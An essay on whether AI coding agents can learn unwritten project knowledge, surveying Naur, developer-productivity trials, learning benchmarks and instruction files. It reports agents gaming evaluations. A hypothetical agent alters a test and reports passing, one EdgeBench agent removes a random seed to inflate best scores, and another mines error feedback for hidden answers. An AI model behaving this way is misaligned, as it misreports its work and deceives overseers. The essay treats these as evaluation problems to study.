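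The cases are good evidence that people who inherit code do worse than its authors, but weaker evidence that documents cannot carry the knowledge, because in the compiler case the documents did contain it. *Holding A Theory*, a reply to Naur on the Code Poetics blog, argues that both groups in that case had the same information, but only the authors knew which parts mattered. The blogger thinks language models fail in a similar way in an unfamiliar codebase, though they are unusually good at following the traces of a theory that its authors left in the code.

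Naur's argument from resemblance also proves less than he wanted. It rules out a rulebook, so it is a reason to doubt that a list of instructions in CLAUDE.md can replace a maintainer. But it doesn't show that no machine could. Neural networks recognise faces without anyone having stated the criteria, and a model might pick up a project's resemblances from examples in its context, as it can pick up a house style from three reports.

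### An odd retry rule

An agent can read some of what a developer knows about a project in the code, the tests and the version history. It can discover more by experiment, for example by running the program with unusual inputs. The rest, such as the reasons for decisions, customers' habits, and failures that nobody wrote up, exists only in people's heads.

Suppose a payment service retries a failed charge after one second, then two, then four, but for one bank it waits eleven minutes and retries only once. A manager asks an agent to make all failed payments recover within a minute.

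The agent can learn from the code exactly what the rule does and that a test checks for the eleven minutes. The version history gives it a date, an author and the message "Lengthen retry delay for this bank". It can also experiment by sending charges to the bank's test system and interrupting the connection. But if the test system records every charge immediately, while the live one sometimes takes ten minutes, the experiment would make the delay look pointless. The agent would have to experiment on the live system, and risk customers' money, to find out why the delay is needed.

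The team knows that two years ago a quick retry charged 400 customers twice on a payday. A developer then settled on an eleven-minute delay in a phone call with an engineer at the bank. An agent that doesn't know this may well shorten the delay, change the test to match and report that all the tests pass.

The mistake would not happen if a one-sentence comment explained that the bank may record a charge ten minutes late, so an earlier retry can charge the customer twice. The agent could then look for a way to check a charge's status before retrying, or explain to the manager why one minute is unsafe for this bank. This takes reasoning, but no experience beyond what the comment records. Much of what only people know could be written down in the same way, and it supports the third premise only until someone does so.

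A harder test comes a year later, when someone proposes instant refunds. The developer who dealt with the double charges immediately sees that the service might refund a payment the bank has not yet recorded, which is the kind of resemblance Naur had in mind. A strong model with the comment in front of it would probably make the connection too, but the comment is in the retry code, the agent is working on refunds, and the project has thousands of comments. The developer recalls the relevant fact from experience when it is needed. This is the most plausible form of the third premise for ordinary software, and it means that part of the difficulty is finding the relevant information.

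### How much people write down

Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, measured how much of this knowledge is written down. They collected the bug reports, proposals, reviews and code comments linked to 63 commits (recorded changes) from five widely used open-source Java projects, and two annotators labelled every sentence that gave part of the reasoning. The goal of the change was recorded for 61 commits, and the need for it was recorded for 34. Alternatives that the developers had considered were recorded for nine, side effects for two, and constraints on the solution for none.

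The reasons developers do record are often far from the code. One commit to OkHttp, a library for making web requests, removed support for a security feature, and the commit message gives only that goal. A code comment and two bug discussions explain that the feature could crash programs on Android 4.4, and one of the discussions lists workarounds. Sun and colleagues built a tool in which a language model reads all the linked texts together. It found 93% of the sentences that gave a goal, a need or an alternative, though only about half of the sentences it picked out were correct. Agents can therefore recover most of what people recorded, if they look in the right places.

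Some gaps are harmless, because the reason for a change is often obvious from the change itself. The study doesn't show how many of the 29 commits without a stated need had a reason that a later developer would miss. It also left out chat and mailing lists, which were not consistently available. Missing constraints matter more, because an agent is likely to break a constraint it has no information about, such as the eleven-minute delay.

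People who build coding agents also find that the codebase doesn't record everything developers know. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 of them at 12 organisations, followed by a survey of 80 more. One interviewee said developers pass on some knowledge by word of mouth. A developer can ask a colleague why the code looks as it does, but "the model has no way to ask". Loading more of the project into the context did not help, and sometimes obscured the important information.

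A harness can let a model ask for knowledge it lacks. Some of the teams had agents stop and ask a person, and 83.5% of the survey's respondents rated this effective. A further practice, turning recurring knowledge into written instructions, had the approval of 83.8%. These figures are opinions, not measurements, and asking helps only if the agent notices that it lacks something. *PRAXIS* (2026), a study of unwritten project knowledge, describes an agent that did not notice. Its task depended on an agreement between components that appeared nowhere in the requirement or the code it could see, and it confidently submitted a tidy implementation that failed every test. A new employee may be equally unaware of such an agreement, but has colleagues who may mention it without being asked.

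### Whether an agent can have a theory

Some readers of Naur conclude that language models cannot do a programmer's work at all. Dave (2025) takes this view in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, an essay on ratfactor.com, and admits to arguing from authority. Dave borrows Ryle's image of a farmer who can stroll along a path only after digging and laying gravel to make it. In the same way, Dave says, people build theories by doing the work, whereas a language model trains on the text the work leaves behind. A model can appear to explain a program, but Dave considers this an illusion.

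This is a fair objection to a model that has only read code. It applies less well to agents, because they try changes out and get practice at the work itself when they are trained by reward on coding tasks. Ryle's definition also makes the objection harder to sustain, because it describes a theory largely by what its owner can do, such as explain, justify and answer questions. If an agent can do all of this reliably for a given program, it is unclear what the word "illusion" would describe.

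In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke says he thinks agents do build theories and then lose them. As evidence, Goedecke points to agents' logs, which are full of guesses about how a system works, tests of those guesses and revisions. Goedecke often races one or more agents to debug a problem, and they sometimes win. Goedecke allows that agents may be good only at familiar kinds of program, or that their theories may be local and fail when many changes pile up. For now, Goedecke still makes most of the judgements, rejecting about 80% of agents' output at a glance because it doesn't fit a mental model of the system, and putting only about 10% into proposed changes. This is one engineer's practice, but it suggests that when people and agents work together, the person holds the lasting theory.

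Goedecke thinks the main problem is that an agent has to start again in every session. He suggests that the next big advance will be a way to keep theories for longer, either by changing the weights or by using contexts that hold weeks of work. The agent can reread the code, so it permanently loses only remarks that nobody saved, such as a developer mentioning the telephone call with the bank.

Two other works from 2026 start from the same forgetfulness and propose recording the theory outside the mind. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues, directly against Naur, that a program's theory must be mainly in its code, where people and machines can run it and check it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) instead presents a programming language and environment built on the idea that well-written natural language can convey a theory. In the payment example, code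 can enforce the eleven minutes and a test can catch changes to them, but only prose can record why they are there. Both approaches depend on somebody knowing the reason and thinking it worth writing down.

Edward Yang, another software engineer, describes the gap as one of judgement in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*. Yang imagines asking an agent for a small command-line calculator. Most people would be annoyed if the agent also built crash reporting and usage tracking, but if the calculator were about to go to real users, leaving out automated tests would be negligent. A senior engineer knows which situation applies without being told, because they have read the documents, talked to other teams and done small starter tasks.

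Yang sees three ways an agent might get a project's surrounding context. Someone could write it out each time, the agent could collect it, partly by talking to people, or the agent could absorb it on the job through continual learning. Even continual learning would be limited in speed, as would keeping notes, because nobody knows what happens when a feature reaches customers until it does. Yang therefore doubts that the length of task agents can finish, as measured by the research organisation METR, will keep growing on trend once projects need more context than a harness can supply on the spot.

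### Patel and Amodei on the codebase as memory

Patel raised the issue with Amodei in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that a lack of learning on the job did not seem to be what stopped coding agents from doing everything end to end. He said that being unfamiliar with the codebase, or not having worked at the company for a year, did not rank high among the complaints he saw about Claude Code.

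Patel suggested that programming might be a special case, because the codebase is an "external scaffold of memory" that few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his view. If reading the codebase into context gives the model everything a person would have learned on the job, that one reading replaces six months of getting to know the code. Later in the interview he was more cautious, describing in-context learning as similar to a person's learning on the job but somewhat weaker and shorter-term. He expected it, together with broad training, to provide most of what was needed, and saw a good chance that researchers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

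Each of them is right about part of the knowledge. Amodei's answer works for whatever an agent can read, and reading code does take up much of a new developer's first year. But his answer assumes that the codebase holds what the developer needed, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that it often lacks the reasons. The lack of complaints is also weak evidence, because an engineer who knows a project fills the gaps without much thought, by rejecting a bad change or adding a sentence to the prompt. The agent builders whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed that same spring did complain about unwritten knowledge.

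Patel then asked why experienced developers had been less productive with AI in a major METR study the year before. He recalled a 20% drop in merged output, but the study had measured how long tasks took. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and guessed that coding models gave a total speedup of 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

### METR's trials

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.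 They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and complexity, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge. The evidence on unwritten knowledge comes from the developers' own accounts. One compared the AI to a new contributor. Another said a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of backward compatibility, but the model lacked this information and it was very hard to convey. The slowdown also seemed larger on the tasks developers knew best, although the researchers warn that the samples are too small to rely on such comparisons.

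Cursor, however, showed one developer a helper function in their own project that they had not known existed. Developers can work on a codebase for years without knowing everything in it, and agents are good at searching.

The trial measured how an AI tool with no experience of a project affected the work of developers who had that experience whether or not they were allowed to use AI. Although it is often treated as a test of whether AI can replace project experience, it didn't test that, and it can't show how much better the tool would have done with five years of experience on the project.

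The result is also out of date. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges include zero. METR considers these data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% withheld tasks they did not want to do without it.

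METR's other estimates are larger but less reliable. METR's transcript analysis (2026) used a model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5- to 13-fold, which METR regards as a soft upper bound. In METR's survey (2026) of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, and median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how much developers had overestimated their speed in the first trial.

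The ten returning developers are the most relevant group for the third premise. They knew their projects at least as well as before, and the tools had not been learning those projects in the meantime. If unwritten knowledge had been the main cause of the 19% slowdown, better general models should not have removed the slowdown. The change in the estimates therefore fits Greenblatt's view that agents in 2025 were held back mostly by confusion and weak reasoning. This evidence is only suggestive, because the developers had also become more practised with AI and chose which tasks to submit.

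## Whether agents improve with practice inside one long task

An agent that works on a problem for twelve hours usually ends with a better result than it had after one. It may have learned from its failures, as Patel's saxophone pupil does. But it has also had more attempts, which help even without learning. If a blind guess succeeds one time in ten, ten guesses will include at least one success 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A chart of the best score so far rises whether or not the agent learns.

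*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had agents play newly invented text games several times in a row. In a condition where agents kept nothing from one game to the next, Claude Opus 5 averaged 36.6 points and did slightly worse in later games than in earlier ones. Yet its best game in each run averaged 53.4. That gap of about 17 points comes from ordinary variation, but a best-so-far chart would have made it look like progress.

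An agent can also exploit the effect. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose task was to write a program that plays the dungeon game NetHack. The agent removed the program's fixed random seed so that the scores would vary more, then submitted repeatedly. Its 311 submissions averaged 484, and the best scored 1,501.

A test of learning therefore needs a control that gets the same chances to succeed without the experience. One method gives the control the same total time but restarts it from scratch every few hours. Another scores each agent on the same number of attempts but lets only one practise beforehand. Both methods compare stateful with stateless runs, as *Continual Learning Bench* does for sequences of separate tasks.

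### An obscure board game

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built EBR-bench around Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models probably didn't memorise it in training, and because it combines long-term strategy with turn-by-turn tactics (*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, 2026). It also needs little spatial reasoning, so weak vision should not hold a model back. The benchmark uses the first five days of the game's campaign, which take an experienced person two to four hours. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives, and the agent has to find out what they are.

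Most of the difficulty comes from a mechanic called fatigue. The player builds a deck of 24 cards, fatigue removes cards from the top, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck therefore serves as health, time and resources. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and lasts about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 and lasts about five.

In July 2026, Epoch AI published results for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro over as many as 30 consecutive playthroughs of a game. The agents had the rulebook, a card database and a place for notes, and they knew that only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives of an experienced human player. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost 2.1 cards a round, closer to random play than to the experienced player. The agents outscored models from the year before only because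 they started higher.

They also explored very little. A strong deck can allow twice the score of a weak one, and the basic choices alone give 32 types of deck. Depending on the model, the agents used the same type in anywhere from half to all of their practice games.

Epoch AI then gave the agents all the advice that one experienced player could think of, much like the written notes in Patel's saxophone story. This added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, which Epoch AI considered modest for what was nearly an answer key. A better guide, with a specific deck and explicit steps to follow, later produced a larger gain, so the first test had understated how much written advice could help. Still, it is much easier to write instructions for one fixed stretch of one game than for maintaining a payroll program.

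### Adding a control

Epoch AI hired an outside auditor, Generality Labs, to review the first version of the benchmark, and summarises the findings in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The auditor praised the game as a test of play but thought the setup brought out less learning than the models were capable of. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditor's recommendations included forcing the agents to reorganise their notes, warning them before each compaction and giving them many more playthroughs.

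Epoch AI declined these three suggestions. It regards keeping good notes and coping with compaction as part of the ability it wants to measure. It had already tried runs of 18 playthroughs and dropped them because the extra practice made little difference for its cost. This policy is sensible for finding out how agents behave as shipped, but it means a low score on EBR-bench cannot establish that fixed weights limit learning. Epoch AI agrees that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn.

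The paper introduced a control, which it calls the ablated learning score. In the main run, an agent plays ten times, eight for practice and two for the score, and the better of those two is its result. In the control run, the agent plays only twice, aiming for the highest possible score from the start, and the better result again counts. An agent that achieves 9 objectives after practice and 7 without it has a learning score of 2. Luck helps both runs equally because each has two scored playthroughs, and anything the model learned in training raises both results.

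The learning scores were zero or negative when the auditor reported. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3.

For the human comparison, 15 people played between mid-July and mid-August, though two dropped out. They earned $30 an hour plus bonuses for good scores, and played through a text interface built on the same game engine as the agents' version. The best of them achieved all 21 objectives. Because people can't be made to forget eight playthroughs, Epoch AI compared each person's last two playthroughs with their first two. This may exaggerate how much people learned, since they knew the early playthroughs didn't count, but the records suggest that everyone was trying in those too.

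GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to the summary of an October update on *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing that researcher's reports. The card lets players bypass fatigue management and efficient travel, which are much of what the game tests. The best human player had also exploited it, while earlier models had used it without discovering its full potential. Epoch AI now bans the card. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without it, so the older results probably remain comparable.

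The ban makes EBR-bench a better test of all-round skill but a slightly less realistic model of a job. A developer who notices that one library call makes half the payroll program unnecessary has learned something valuable, and no employer would ban the call. We can't tell from the perfect scores whether Astra found the trick through practice or saw it when it first read the card, and a measure of learning would need to separate the two.

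By early December 2026 the July headline was out of date. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Presumably the 5 objectives that Opus 5.5 gained in one setting did not carry over to the standard one. The new models' weights stay fixed during play, as the July models' did, so the earlier flat curves showed a limit of those particular models, not of fixed weights. Since the human learning scores may be inflated, "almost as much" may understate how much the agents learn compared with humans on this game.

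### Games whose rules contradict common sense

Choosing an obscure task only partly prevents an agent from relying on prior knowledge. Li and colleagues designed 20 text games in which common sense is often misleading. In one, stealing a coworker's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. An agent plays each game five times, or ten times for the harder games, and can learn the rules only by acting and reading the response.

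The no-memory condition from the opening example is the control. In the other condition, the harness puts the complete record of earlier games into the prompt. Opus 5 improved by 11.4 points from its first games to its last with the record, but fell by 5.1 points without it. Kimi K3 improved by 16.9 points with the record and by 0.3 without it. Both conditions involved the same repetition, so repetition alone can't explain the gains with the record.

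Opus 5 improved even more in a harness designed for it, gaining 27.1 points in Claude Code and 21.3 in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Claude Code also started with no knowledge of the games. Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to companies training their models on their own harnesses. Like the earlier results, these scores measure the model and its harness together.

They also recruited college students, 21 to 30 for each game, and report that the best students peaked higher than any agent, at 84.3 points against 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. But the human figure is for the best of more than twenty players in each game, which raises it, while the agent's is an average over three runs. Averaged over all their games, the same top players scored 53.5 points and the agent 62.3.

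The difference in behaviour is more informative. In games that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, people varied their sequences of actions more than agents did. After a disappointing game, people set a new personal best in the next game 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. This fits the results from EBR-bench, where agents had favourite decks. One agent made the problem worse with its own notes. After a single combination of ingredients failed, it wrote that it should avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

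In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change each time while the underlying rule stays the same. This slowed learning for most models. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per game when nothing changed and 2.23 when things did, while Opus 5's improvement fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. In one run, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. Weaker agents sometimes kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed. A codebase also changes while people work on it, so a lesson tied to line 40 of a file soon stops being useful, but one about why the bank needs a long delay may last for years.

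### What the model keeps between moves

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, an organisation that runs benchmarks of general reasoning. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. An agent loses points for using more. This controls for blind search in a different way, because every random try counts as an action.

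The people who set the baseline were not unusually weak players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that only two of 12 testers finished all six levels of one game, and three of 13 finished all nine levels of another. The baselines for late levels therefore come from players good enough to reach them.

In the summer of 2026 leading models did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the cause to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, the model's score on the public games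 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but ARC Prize found the same effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. In ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7%. In a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, it scored 99.9%.

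The two figures come from different settings for how long the model thinks. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% when working from notes and 98.6% when its reasoning state was preserved. At the lowest setting, with extra thinking switched off, it still scored 96.7% with its reasoning state preserved, well above its score from notes at the highest setting.

This is the clearest measurement so far of how much is lost when a model relies on notes. Codex preserves something similar in its encrypted item. On ARC-AGI-3, the loss was about 36 percentage points for one strong model, Astra, even though its notes were good. ARC Prize was impressed by their precision and by the compact shorthand Astra made up for each game to record lengths, coordinates and planned moves. The result partly supports the claim that context cannot replace experience, because the model's own summary was a poor substitute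 for its experience. But it also counts against the claim, because a better-kept context recovered the loss with no change to the weights.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra at the highest setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after agents could solve the games. It now says that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics.

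In another harness, Astra could also run code. While playing a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth that compared its predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, as ARC Prize points out, so the comparison with people is unfair. But this setup is close to how a software agent would normally work, and the programs remain after the context is gone.

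ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules, closed goals and no randomness. Its testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, so each game involves perhaps ten minutes of human learning. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence.

### Twelve hours on realistic tasks

EdgeBench, which the Chinese company ByteDance published in July 2026, comes closer to a working week. Of its 134 tasks, 36 are in systems and software engineering, and the others cover science and machine learning, optimisation, professional documents, formal mathematics and games. The software tasks use production-grade code and may require thousands of lines of changes, or more than 100,000 in the largest cases. Human experts took 57 hours per task on average.

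Zhu and colleagues collected about 38,000 hours of work from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and three other models, in runs of at least 12 hours. In each run, an agent works in one isolated environment, where it can run its own tests. When it submits its work, a separate judge runs hidden checks and returns a score or a diagnosis.

Progress on single tasks was uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far followed a smooth curve:

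S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, Smax is the score the curve approaches, tmid is the time at which it reaches half of Smax, and β sets how steeply it rises. An invented agent with Smax = 60, tmid = 2 hours and β = 0.8 scores 60/2 = 30 after two hours, when tmid/t is 1. After four hours, (2/4)^0.8 is 0.574, so the score is 60/1.574, or about 38. After twelve it is about 48. The first two hours add 30 points, the next two add 8, and the eight after that add 10. Another twelve would add about 4.

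Zhu and colleagues also offer a theory of why progress takes this shape, in which a task consists of many small units of score and each unit earned makes some of the others easier to earn. For example, a program that compiles makes it possible to debug, and a working debugger makes it possible to tune performance. Growth is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains. If x is the share of the attainable score already earned, growth is proportional to x(1 − x). They measure time on a logarithmic scale because they assume that harder parts of a task require multiplicatively more searching, and the formula follows.

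The formula explains 99.8% of the variation in the average curves, and a curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest to within a point. This makes the formula useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that the agents are learning. A best-so-far score never falls, and its gains slow over time even when the agent is only guessing. Zhu and colleagues fitted other S-shaped curves to the same data, including a type that blind repetition can produce. That type had a typical error of 0.404 points, against 0.390 for their preferred formula. They acknowledge that the data alone can't distinguish between the closest candidates.

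Smax is the score a particular model was approaching over the hours measured, not a firm limit. Zhu and colleagues warn that longer runs may let a model complete more of a task.

### Continuous runs against fresh starts

Their evidence for learning comes from a separate experiment on 17 tasks. Opus 4.8 either worked for 12 hours without a break or made six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from nothing, with the best of the six counted as its score. The continuous run scored 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1. So an agent with no memory of its earlier attempts could reach most of the final score, and working continuously raised the score by about a fifth over the restarts.

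The 6.9 points can't all be attributed to learning, because a restarted agent loses its work as well as its experience. If a task needs five hours of typing, an agent can't finish it in a two-hour attempt, however well it understands the problem.

A smaller test in the same paper helps separate the two. It used a Ralph loop, in which the harness starts a new agent with an empty context at least every two hours but keeps the files, a progress note and the judge's feedback. Over 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 43.4 this way and 42.6 in a continuing session, while GPT-5.4 scored 27.6 and 26.1. Results varied a lot between tasks. The loop raised GPT-5.5's score from 18.4 to 22.0 on rewriting Git in another programming language, but lowered it from 62.5 to 41.7 on a database-backend task. On average, though, restarting with an empty context did not lower scores when the files were kept. The two experiments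 used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the benefit of a continuous run is in the files, which a software project keeps anyway.

One run shows how an agent can improve over twelve hours. GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave, and only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved its best score. During the fifth hour, the judge's feedback on each component showed that the weakest of the valuable parts was the motion of the two black holes. The agent concentrated on that part and raised its score from 64 to 89, which lifted the total from 52.3 to 59.7. The final total was 67.0. The agent was doing directed search, using feedback to choose what to try next, and much of human debugging works the same way. Whether to call this learning or search seems a matter of taste.

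### Longer contexts and compaction

Zhu and colleagues also ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. The agent scored 5.8 points higher with the longer window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, although it had the same files in both conditions.

The same model showed the opposite effect on EBR-bench. Epoch AI ran five models twice, once compacting the history at 250,000 tokens and once only when the window was about 90% full. With early compaction, Opus 4.8 did slightly better, GPT-5.5 did much better, and Claude Fable 5 did much worse. The two large differences were each between two and three objectives out of 21, as much as most leading models gained from practice in October.

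| Test | Model | Change in what the model keeps | Effect on score, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning kept; compaction instead of deletion | +25.0 |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning kept, against chosen notes only (highest setting) | +35.9 |
| EBR-bench | GPT-5.5 | Compaction at 250,000 tokens instead of a nearly full window | +13.3 |
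| EBR-bench | Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | +3.4 |
| EBR-bench | Claude Fable 5 | The same | −11.9 |
| EdgeBench, after 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.8 | One million tokens instead of 200,000 | +4.4 |

No single rule covers these results. A long history of old card positions may distract a model more than a long history of source code, and models differ in how well they handle either. So a flat learning curve from one harness setting is weak evidence about the model. The curve would need to stay flat under several settings before it could be cited as evidence of a limit of fixed weights.

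### The three-month doubling

The most quoted claim from EdgeBench is that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. Zhu and colleagues selected 18 tasks on which models scored similarly on their first attempt, averaging about 7 points, and measured how many points each model added in two hours. This gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on the previous best, so the growth did not come only from submitting more often.

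The similar starting scores remove some of the advantage of prior knowledge, but not all of it, since a model may know how to repair a program that it couldn't write correctly the first time. This part of the study also had no restart control, and a stronger model's independent retries would improve faster too. "Speed of improvement in two hours" would be a more accurate name for the quantity. It can't keep doubling for long on the same tasks, because scores stop at 100. Still, an eightfold rise in seven months is too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with the results on EBR-bench between July and December.

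### From a game to a codebase

A newcomer to a game with hidden rules, like a newcomer to an unfamiliar codebase, has to guess how the system works, test the guess and keep the result. Opus 5 showed a tiny version of the recognition Naur described when it noticed that a new boss resembled earlier ones.

Games give much better feedback than software development. A game shows the result of each action immediately and accurately, with almost no effort. The eleven-minute retry rule in the payment example had no test like that, and the consequences of a design decision may take a year to appear. A player can also find out everything that matters by playing, but an agent can't discover a decision made over the telephone by working on the code.

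EdgeBench's software tasks avoid some of these problems, since they use real code and hidden tests. Opus 4.8 scored 67.4 on them after 12 hours, its best result in any of the six areas. But the tasks still provide a judge that returns a score, which few software teams have, and an agent can learn to raise that score without doing the task. While developing a fluid-dynamics task, Zhu and colleagues saw an agent use more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from its reported errors. It scored a perfect 1.0 without solving the physics, while the best legitimate attempt scored 0.165. The team revised or excluded tasks that agents exploited in similar ways.

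Software is easier than the games in one respect. An agent playing Earthborne Rangers has only its notes and a compacted history, while a software agent also has the code it has written. The results of the Ralph loop suggest that having the code matters a good deal. So even if the curve on EBR-bench had stayed flat, it would have been a poor reason to expect a flat curve in software.

The largest difference between these tests and a developer's experience is duration. Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, and an EdgeBench task takes an expert about 57 hours. The developers in METR's first trial averaged five years on their projects. An agent that improves over a few dozen hours of play contradicts the simpler view that a model with fixed weights cannot get better with practice, but it doesn't contradict Byrnes, whose doubts concern years of learning.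 Developers also practice on many separate tasks in the same code, while in all of these tests the run ends when the task does.

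## Written memory: notes, retrieval and self-edited harnesses

For practice on one task to help with the next, someone or something has to write down what the agent learned. Patel told the saxophone story to argue that writing things down isn't enough. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied in August 2025 in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. Lambert agreed that language models don't learn as people do, but saw no more reason for them to do so than for an airliner to fly like a bird. Lambert expected stronger models, given more of the relevant material, to eventually do what Patel wanted without a new learning algorithm.

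If Lambert is right, a memory should be judged by whether it makes the next task go better. A small example shows how the main kinds of memory work. Suppose two overtime tests in the payroll program fail on any computer whose clock isn't set to UTC, the international standard time, unless the developer adds the flag --tz=UTC to the test command. An agent that doesn't know about the flag looks for a nonexistent bug and spends forty minutes learning that the tests only need the flag.

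### Files the agent reads at the start

The simplest place for the lesson is the project's instruction file, which is CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for Codex and many other agents. Someone adds the line "Run the payroll tests with --tz=UTC", and the harness puts it into the context window of every later session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends adding a line when the agent makes the same mistake a second time or when a developer types the same correction as in the last session, so a person has to notice the repetition.

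Codex can also write notes for itself. Claude Code does this by default, but Codex users have to switch the feature on, according to OpenAI's *Memories* as of May 2026. Codex turns past sessions into files in the background, once a session has been idle for a while. It skips short sessions, and it may skip a round of note-writing when the user is close to a usage limit.

The flag can get lost in several ways. The agent decides what to save, and Anthropic's descriptions differ on whether it would save this lesson. One lists build commands and debugging insights among the things Claude Code saves, while another excludes past debugging fixes. Both harnesses keep the agent's notes on one machine, so a colleague's agent will need another forty minutes to find the flag. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex collects instruction files from the project's top folder downwards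 and stops at a combined 32 kilobytes. It reaches the files closest to the work last, so in a large project it drops the most specific instructions first.

The model may fail to follow a written instruction even when it is in the context window. Anthropic recommends using a hook for anything that must happen every time. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, whatever the model does.

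### When the line goes stale

Suppose the team later moves the payroll tests to another folder and nobody updates CLAUDE.md. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied a real case of this in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*. The AGENTS.md file of pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, gave the command for running one group of tests. The tests moved in July 2026, but two later edits to the file left the old command in place. The researchers planted eight bugs and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix them.

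The agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. The folder no longer existed, so the command found no tests. But the agents usually passed its output through a second program that shows only the last few lines, and the shell reports only whether the last program succeeded, so the harness recorded a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the repair ran no tests.

The stale instruction did little damage. The agents fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, though Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls per run instead of 5.8. Deleting the line didn't save Sonnet any tool calls, because it then had to work out how to run the tests. But in all 732 runs of the study, which also covered two other stale instructions, no agent corrected an instruction file or suggested that someone should. The prompt asked only for a bug fix, so the agents weren't disobeying it. Still, an agent will run into the missing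 folder in every session until somebody edits the file, whereas a developer would remember it after the first time.

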